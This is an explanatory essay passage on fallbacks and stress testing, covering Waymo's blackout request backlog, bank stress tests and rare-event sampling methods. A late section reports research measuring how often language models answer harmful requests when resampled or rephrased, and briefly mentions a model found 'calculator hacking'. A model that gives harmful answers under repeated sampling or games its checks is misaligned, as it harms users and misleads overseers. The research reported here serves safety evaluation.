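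The theorem also assumes that an action safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The drivers' strike breaks this assumption for the bus app, because the morning of the strike looks like any other in the app's data. Most importantly, the mentor must be available at every step, answer before the learner has to act, and be almost always safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that without such a mentor, it may be better not to use the system at all.

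*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to learners that must also perform a task well in an environment where some mistakes are permanent. This setting is closer to real uses such as surgery or driving, but the result still depends on a mentor who answers every question in time.

### When every car asks at once

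On 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city. When a car is unsure how to proceed, it contacts a remote worker, who can recommend an action but does not drive the car.

The cars could treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But they sometimes sent a request for confirmation first. The outage caused a spike in these requests, and the backlog left some cars waiting in already congested streets. Waymo suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park.

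Some of the waiting cars blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo told the state regulator this happened in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's transport agency, SFMTA, cited reports of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, so firefighters who needed a car moved could have to wait for help. Waymo acknowledged the delays at a city hearing described by SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

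An example with invented figures shows how such a backlog can grow. Suppose each of 1,000 cars asks for help about once every 250 minutes, which makes four requests a minute. Ten remote workers can each handle one request a minute, or ten in total. If the requests are independent, more than ten will arrive in only about 0.3% of minutes, so the team looks more than large enough. But in a blackout the requests are not independent, because many cars ask for help at the same time for the same reason.

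| Total requests per minute | Waiting after one hour | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | almost none | almost none |
| 12 | 120 | 12 minutes |
| 15 | 300 | 30 minutes |

At 12 requests a minute, demand is only 20% above capacity, but the backlog grows by two every minute. Even if requests fell to four a minute after an hour, the team would need another 20 minutes to clear it. Waiting cars can also block others, which then request help too. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. He added that poor queue management can cause longer delays than a staff shortage.

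Waymo's main remedy was to have the cars send fewer requests. It gave them more information about power failures so that they could cross dark signals "more decisively", and promised to improve its emergency procedures. In the example, cutting the extra requests from eight a minute to four would lower the total to eight, and no backlog would form.

It is harder to judge whether the cars can safely cross without confirmation. Even if none of the 7,000 crossings led to a collision, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the collision rate of about one in 2,300. A person also approved some of those crossings, so they are weaker evidence of what the cars would do alone.

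The remedy also addresses only power failures. On 4 July 2026, Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked streets for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). Information about dark signals would not have helped. The mayor then asked for statewide standards for driverless cars during major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

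Experts did not consider the blackout an exotic event. Axios quoted Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, as saying, "California loses power all the time." Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that what happened looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That fits Waymo's own account. Each car had a reasonable rule for asking for human help, but the company had too few people to answer when much of the fleet asked at once.

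### When stopping does harm

The penalty for abstaining in Chow's rule can change with circumstances. Suppose a collision at a dark traffic signal has a penalty of 100,000. If a remote worker answers within seconds and the short wait has a penalty of 1, a car should ask for help whenever its chance of a collision is above one in 100,000. If the wait is 12 minutes and might hold up an ambulance, the penalty could be 100, and the car should ask only when that chance is above one in 1,000. A car that still uses the ordinary threshold in a blackout will ask too often, and each request lengthens the wait for other cars.

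Stopping is safe when nothing gets worse while the system waits. A chatbot that says "I don't know" leaves its user no worse informed. A patient who stays in hospital until a doctor is free loses some time, and perhaps occupies a bed that someone else needs. A parked car can wait for hours, but a plane cannot stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a traffic lane is still an obstacle. Smith argues that a car that pauses in the lane for help, in a way a human driver would not, should not count as fully able to handle its own failures.

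Stopping is also more dangerous when many systems do it at once, just as withdrawing from a falling market is more dangerous when many funds do.

Continuing to drive can be just as harmful, as when Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes. Making a fleet more decisive reduces unnecessary stops but may also remove some necessary ones. The better remedy is a fallback that does not depend on an immediate answer, such as having the car leave the traffic lane before it asks for help.

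Some systems need a substitute because their users must decide even when the system abstains. If an AI weather model abstains as a hurricane approaches, the city still has to decide whether to evacuate. Abstaining is useful there only if forecasters have kept a better alternative running, such as a physics-based model, and can switch to it.

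## Stress testing before the event

A fallback can also fail if nobody has tested it under severe conditions. Waymo's remote workers coped on ordinary days but fell behind when many cars sent requests for help at once. A stress test deliberately puts a system under severe conditions that rarely occur in ordinary use. For example, simulating a blackout with 1,000 cars might have revealed the shortage of workers before the real blackout.

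| Question | Method | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the system survive this scenario? | Scenario test | The bank stays solvent if house prices fall by 30% |
| Which scenario would break it? | Reverse stress test, automated search | The bank fails if interest rates rise by 1.8 percentage points |
| How often would it break? | Importance sampling, splitting | The car hits a pedestrian once in a million trips |

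A bank that survives a stress test of falling house prices may still fail when interest rates rise. A supervisor who knows that a rate rise would ruin the bank still doesn't know how likely a rate rise is.

### From a recession to a capital ratio

Bank supervisors run the best-known scenario tests. A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything and paid its debts, so it is the amount the bank can lose before becoming insolvent. Supervisors compare capital with risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more.

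Every year the US Federal Reserve designs a hypothetical severe recession and uses models to estimate what each large bank would earn and lose. In the 2026 scenario for 32 banks, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices by 39%, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

Suppose a bank has $120 billion of capital and $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, a capital ratio of 12%. In the scenario, it loses $65 billion on loans and $15 billion on trading but earns $50 billion from its other business. If we ignore tax and hold risk-weighted assets constant, its capital falls to $90 billion and its ratio to 9%.

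The result determines how much capital the bank must hold in normal times. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the rule:

stress capital buffer = starting ratio − lowest projected ratio + one year of planned dividends

With dividends worth 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, this bank's buffer is 12% − 9% + 0.5% = 3.5%. This is added to a minimum of 4.5%, so the bank needs a ratio of at least 8% to avoid limits on its dividends.

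The tested banks' common equity ratio has more than doubled since 2009, though supervisors also tightened other capital rules in that period. More capital helps in almost any crisis, including one that the test scenarios don't cover. But the test examines each bank separately and leaves out the losses that troubled banks would cause one another, so the hedge funds of August 2007 would have looked safe in a similar test.

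### The companies that passed 24 times

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee American home loans. From 2002, their regulator required them to hold enough capital to survive a ten-year stress test. Experts called the test state of the art, and prominent economists put the risk that a company meeting its standard would become insolvent at "effectively zero". Both companies passed for 24 quarters in a row. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control. The rescue eventually cost the US Treasury $187.5 billion.

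In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate loans, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. The regulator had fitted its model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it, although lenders had since changed how they chose borrowers. During the crisis, four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as the model predicted.

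The scenario was also too mild. It copied house prices in one southern region between 1984 and 1993, with a total fall of 11%. Prices nationally fell by 18% in the crisis. Worse, the scenario had prices rising for the first ten quarters, when new loans are at growing risk of default.

To separate the two causes, Frame and colleagues refitted the model every quarter and added information such as borrowers' credit scores. With those changes, the test would have shown a capital shortage about a year before the companies failed. If it had also used the actual fall in house prices, it would have shown the shortage at the end of 2006. Nobody could have known that price path in 2006, so the earlier date depends on hindsight. Refitting the model required only loan data that were already arriving, and would have raised predicted defaults from 2005 onwards.

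A third weakness, harder to fix, was that the test covered only loans the companies already held. The loans that ruined them dated mostly from 2007 and 2008. Including future business would have meant guessing how many loans the companies would buy and how risky those loans would be. Regulators had debated this in the 1990s and decided it was not worth the trouble.

Frame and colleagues do not count the mild scenario as a fault in the test, because a scenario severe enough to rule out any failure might require companies to hold so much capital that the requirement would cost more than the crisis it prevented. That is fair, but a regulator who accepts a limited scenario should report only that the companies can survive an 11% fall, which is a much weaker claim than saying they are safe.

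### A severe scenario in the wrong direction

The Federal Reserve models its scenarios on American recessions since the Second World War, and interest rates usually fall in a recession. So in its severe scenario for 2022, short-term rates stayed near zero and long-term rates fell. Over the following year, the Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero to more than 4.5% in response to inflation.

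Suppose a bank holds ten-year bonds that pay 1.5% a year, which it bought for $100 each when that was the market rate.

| Market rate afterwards | Value of each bond | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75% | $107 | 7% gain |
| 1.5% | $100 | none |
| 4% | $80 | 20% loss |

In a recession, these bonds gain value if interest rates fall, no matter how high unemployment rises. Testing a deeper recession would not have revealed the danger if rates fell further as a result.

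Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds. When depositors withdrew their money in March 2023, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss, and it failed within days. Unlike Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which passed their stress tests before they collapsed, it had grown too recently to be included in the 2022 test. Even if the bank had been included, the test's scenario would have been a poor guide to its main risk.

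### Publishing the exam in advance

In 2024, banking groups sued the Federal Reserve because they considered its stress tests too opaque. Michelle Bowman, the governor in charge of supervision, shared their concern and complained that results swung unreasonably from year to year and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal them, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). In October 2025, the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish the equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations of its models.

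The argument for publishing the model is that banks should be able to see how the test works and point out mistakes, since it sets a legal requirement worth billions of dollars to each bank. The argument against is that a bank that knows the model can improve its result without becoming safer. Suppose two kinds of loan are equally profitable, and a bank has room for $100 billion of either.

| | Loss the model predicts | Loss in a real crisis |
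|---|---|---|
| Loan A | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Loan B | $2 billion | $5 billion |

A bank that replaces A with B halves its projected loss but increases its actual loss by a quarter. If many banks do the same, they are all exposed to the same mistake.

Michael Barr, another governor, voted against the proposal. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) predicted this kind of shift, along with temporary hedges that a bank could not maintain in a real crisis. He also expected banks to object only to the parts of a model that raise their requirements, which would weaken the test a little each year. He calculated that the proposed models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The proposal presented a new model of bank revenue as largely offsetting this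 increase, but Barr doubted the offset would last because that model relies partly on the industry's own estimates of income and costs.

While the Federal Reserve considered public comments, it left every bank's buffer unchanged in 2026. Barr (2026) objected to this too in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, calling the existing buffers outdated. Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the banks' combined capital fell by less in the June test than in any test since 2020. The result did not affect how much capital they had to hold.

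*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve adopted the changes on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. The Federal Reserve will invite comments each year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models, and will average each bank's results over two years. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍) adds that averaging starts in 2028 and that the Federal Reserve expects yearly swings in capital requirements to shrink by about half. Banks with large trading businesses will also face two different market shocks each year, and the worse result will count.

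Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure for the swings. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are a bank's results in three successive years, the averaged requirement changes by

(x₃ + x₂)/2 − (x₂ + x₁)/2 = (x₃ − x₁)/2

Averaging a bank's stress test results over two years typically halves the year-to-year change in its buffer requirement when results vary independently around a steady level. But averaging also delays the response to a real increase in risk. If a bank's risk suddenly justifies a buffer of 5% instead of 3%, the first new requirement will be 4%.

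Senator Elizabeth Warren said of the averaging plan that "certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," as quoted by Banking Dive. Barr would prefer to separate the tests from binding capital requirements, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr "worried" about stress test changes for big banks*. Banks would then have less reason to manipulate the results, but also to act on them.

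The earlier failure best supports Barr's concern that publishing models makes them harder to update. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to publish its whole model by law, and Frame and colleagues suggest that this made updates so cumbersome that the regulator never made any. They blame the outdated model rather than companies gaming it. Publication also let them find out what had gone wrong, though only years later. Yearly revision could keep the models from becoming outdated if the Federal Reserve has enough staff to answer the comments and still make changes.

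The remaining problem is familiar in machine learning, where a test set measures little once people have trained on it. Supervisors could publish the models and still keep some scenarios secret until the banks have reported what they own.

### Working backwards from failure

In a reverse stress test, analysts start from the system's failure and ask what could cause it. Suppose a bank has $15 billion of capital and holds $100 billion of the ten-year bonds described above. If the market rate rose 1.8 percentage points, to about 3.3%, the bonds would lose $15 billion in value, and selling them would use up the bank's capital. The analysts then ask what would force the bank to sell, such as depositors withdrawing their money. They don't need to forecast interest rates or assume a recession.

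With several risks, many combinations can cause failure, and analysts usually look for the most likely one. Suppose a bank loses $4 billion for each standard deviation by which interest rates rise and $3 billion for each standard deviation by which property prices fall. A rate rise of 3.75 standard deviations would wipe out its $15 billion of capital, and so would a rate rise of 2.4 combined with a property fall of 1.8. If the two risks are independent and follow bell curves, the combination is about 13 times as likely as the larger rate rise alone.

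The answer depends heavily on the tails of the distributions. If both risks instead follow a Student-t distribution with the same standard deviation and a power-law tail exponent of 3, the large rate rise alone is about 3.6 times as likely as the combination. An analyst who assumed normal distributions would then prepare for two moderate problems when a single extreme one was more likely.

### Searching for failures automatically

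A computer can search far more combinations than a person can. To test a driverless car, engineers describe a simulated scene with a list of numbers, such as the speed of each car and the moment a pedestrian steps out. After each run, the simulator calculates a safety score, for instance the smallest gap between the driverless car and anything else. The search program changes the numbers slightly, keeps the changes that shrink the gap, and repeats this until there is a collision.

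Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, distinguish this kind of search from verification, which tries to prove that no failure exists, and from estimation, which measures how often failures happen. Verification gives the strongest result but covers only the conditions assumed in the proof. Other researchers had proved that a program driving a simulated car up a hill would always reach a required score if the car started at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, the program missed that score in 1.6 of every 100,000 runs.

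A collision found by search may happen across the fleet once a year or once in a billion years, and the search can't show which. Because the program was designed to move towards a collision, the number of runs it needed measures the quality of the search rather than the danger of the road. Sinha and colleagues consider it trivial to show that failures exist in city driving, since any car will hit someone who jumps out close enough in front of it.

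Engineers can still use the result if the failure is cheap to fix. They need to know how often failures would occur when the fix is expensive, when it makes another failure more likely, or when they have to choose between two systems that both fail somewhere.

### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling gives a frequency without waiting for rare failures to occur naturally. Engineers change the simulation so that failures become common, then give each failure a weight that undoes the change. Let P(x) be the probability of run x in ordinary use and Q(x) its probability in the altered simulation. After n runs,

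failure rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the runs that fail

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian only when someone steps into the road and low sun blinds the camera at the same moment. Each happens independently on one trip in 1,000, so they coincide once in a million trips. The engineers make both more common, until they coincide in 10% of runs. Each collision then has a weight of

0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001

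In 900 runs they see about 90 collisions, and 90 × 0.00001/900 gives the correct rate of one in a million. When every failure has the same weight and a share q of the runs fail, the typical error is

relative error = √((1 − q)/(q × n))

which is 10% for q = 0.1 and n = 900. Without steering, the same precision would take about 100 million runs.

The weights are equal here because the engineers knew exactly what causes the collision. Suppose a brake fault also causes a collision once in a million trips, and the altered simulation doesn't make it more common. The chance that 900 runs will include one is less than 0.1%. The engineers will almost always report one collision in a million, with an apparent error of 10%, when the true rate is two in a million. If a brake fault turns up, it will have a weight of about 1 or more, and the estimate will jump to more than one in a thousand.

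Engineers can prevent extreme weights by drawing some runs from ordinary conditions. If these make up 10% of the total, no weight can exceed 10. But 90 ordinary runs are far too few to find the brake fault.

Liu and Feng's accelerated driving tests at the University of Michigan used steered simulation with a real car on a track. The virtual cars around it behaved normally most of the time but made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running a red light, at selected moments. The university's announcement, Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), reports that this cut the necessary test distance by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000, though its headline gives a factor of 1,000. At the higher figure, a test that needed 100 million miles would need 10,000. The accuracy of the estimated crash rate depends on the model of how people drive. If real drivers run red lights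 twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of crashes from that cause will be half the true rate, even if the engineers measure it precisely.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Splitting needs no prior knowledge of what causes the failure, only a score that gets worse as failure approaches. Using the smallest gap as the score, engineers would proceed as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 ordinary trips and find the gap that 10% of them fall below, say 5 metres.
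2. Keep those 100 trips and make small random changes to them, accepting a change only if the gap stays below 5 metres, until there are 1,000 close calls.
3. Find the gap that 10% of the new trips fall below, say 2 metres, and repeat.

The random changes have to follow the same probabilities as ordinary traffic, or the stages will not represent real close calls. If one trip in ten passes each stage and the sixth stage ends in a collision, the collision rate is

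0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

Each stage after the first needs 900 new trips, so the whole calculation takes 5,500. If the trips within each stage were independent, the typical error would be about 23%. Matching that precision with ordinary trips would take about 18.5 million of them. The actual error is larger because trips that descend from the same close call are similar. Estimating the probability of a failure ten times rarer requires only one more stage rather than ten times as many trips.

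Sinha and colleagues compared splitting with ordinary sampling and their own method, which replaces splitting's sharp cut-offs with gradual ones and uses the slope of the safety score to find dangerous runs faster. Each method used the same number of simulations. The table shows the typical error over ten trials as a share of the failure rate.

| Simulated system | Failures per 100,000 runs | Ordinary sampling | Splitting | Sinha and colleagues' method |
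|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing in gusts | 2.3 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Car on a hill | 1.6 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Racing program | about 2.5 | 104% | 101% | 48% |

Splitting did worse than ordinary sampling for the car on a hill. The set of dangerous starting conditions had such an irregular shape that a small change to one seldom produced another.

Sinha and colleagues compared the racing program with another. The two programs had almost identical average scores, 903 and 899, but one did disastrously badly about 2.6 times as often as the other.

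Climate scientists use a similar method for heatwaves. They run many copies of a simulated summer, drop the copies that stay cool, and duplicate the ones that are heating up, with tiny changes so that the duplicates develop differently. In *Solving the lack of data issue for machine learning*, Lancelin, Bouchet and colleagues (2026) write that such techniques reduce the computation needed to sample very rare events by several orders of magnitude.

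They also designed a direct test for AI climate models that need less computing power than physics-based ones. They simulated 100,000 years with a simple physics-based model, trained AI models on only 100 of those years, and compared how often extreme heat and rain occurred in each. A heatwave with a return period of 10,000 years should appear about ten times in the full simulation but has only a 1% chance of appearing in the training data. No historical record could provide such a test, but the test, like Fathom's comparison, would miss any errors in the physics-based model.

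### Rare answers from language models

Importance sampling can also estimate elicitation probabilities, such as the chance that a model answers a harmful request instead of refusing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first showed that one answer per request is too few. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 requests when it gave only its most predictable answer to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. The figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%.

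Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered version of each model and weighted the results, which gave estimates similar to those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from ordinary sampling would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one. They acknowledge that the comparison is weakest for the rarest behaviour. At a rate of one in 10,000, their reference sample of 10,000 answers contains about one harmful answer, too few to confirm the estimate.

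Rephrasing a request, even without trying to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues then used 30% of about 7,700 rephrased requests to forecast the worst results among the other 70%, with good accuracy. But they split the requests at random, and each original request had 25 versions, so for nearly every request in the second group, the first group contained other versions of the same request. Forecasting the response to an unfamiliar kind of request would be harder.

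Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's internal workings. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting instead, which needs only the model's answers. Using prompts assembled from random pieces of text, they tested 12 models for answers that run on far too long, and ten of those also for endless repetition. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its reasoning effort set to high, exceeded 20,000 tokens (word fragments) on about one prompt in 3,000, and GPT-5.4 did so on about one in 76.

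The estimate for Claude took 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with that many prompts would have produced only about one such answer. Eshra and colleagues checked their method against ordinary sampling in four cases where doing so was practical, and the results agreed. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer behaviour.

These rates don't predict results for real users, who seldom type random text. Even switching to a different random-text generator changed the results by up to a factor of about 100. One of Nvidia's models wrote overlong answers to 54.5% of prompts from one generator and 0.93% of prompts from another. Developers can compare models fairly by giving them all the same prompts, but they need realistic prompts, like those in OpenAI's simulation, to estimate a rate for deployment.

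*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* goes much further into the tail, using 8 million generated texts to reach ones that it estimates would occur once in 100 trillion. Nobody can check that figure by ordinary sampling, so confidence in it has to come from the mathematics and checks on less extreme cases.

### Failures that nobody listed

All of these methods assign zero probability to a failure they never sample. Splitting can miss a failure that gives no warning. Suppose a car also crashes on one trip in 100,000 because its software freezes, with no close call beforehand. The first 1,000 trips have a 1% chance of including a freeze. After that, the engineers select trips with small gaps, which are no more likely than others to include a freeze. They will probably report one crash in a million trips, when the true rate is 11 in a million.

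The two financial cases give less support than one might expect to critics' broader objection that stress testers can only try what they can imagine. The test designers knew that house prices can fall by more than 11% and that interest rates can rise, but they chose a scenario that was too mild in one case and went in the wrong direction in the other. Trying larger changes in the same variables, in both directions, could have exposed both weaknesses without requiring anyone to imagine something new.

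Searches also find failures that nobody had described beforehand. Eshra and colleagues asked only for long responses, but in nearly every overlong response from GPT-5.4, the model used its entire allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible answer. Some other models wrote that they were stuck or repeating themselves, then carried on. OpenAI's automated search of simulated conversations also found calculator hacking without looking for it by name, although the researchers already knew about it.

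People still set the limits of each search. Eshra and colleagues chose to measure length and repetition, so their method could find new ways to produce a long answer but would miss a short, dangerous one. Sinha and colleagues point out that every failure in their simulations lies, by definition, within the modelled conditions. Search is therefore good at finding unexpected causes of a harm that people have chosen to measure, provided the simulator can produce those causes.

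For the bus app, a search through snow, traffic and time of day might find that light snow during the school run causes longer delays than heavy snow at noon, which no planner had listed. The search would never find a drivers' strike, because the simulator has no drivers who can refuse to work. A reverse stress test might find one, because a planner who starts from "no bus arrives for three hours" and asks what could cause it has to think about vehicles, fuel, roads and staff, even if the data contains no strikes. The planner could then have the app check each morning whether the buses are running.
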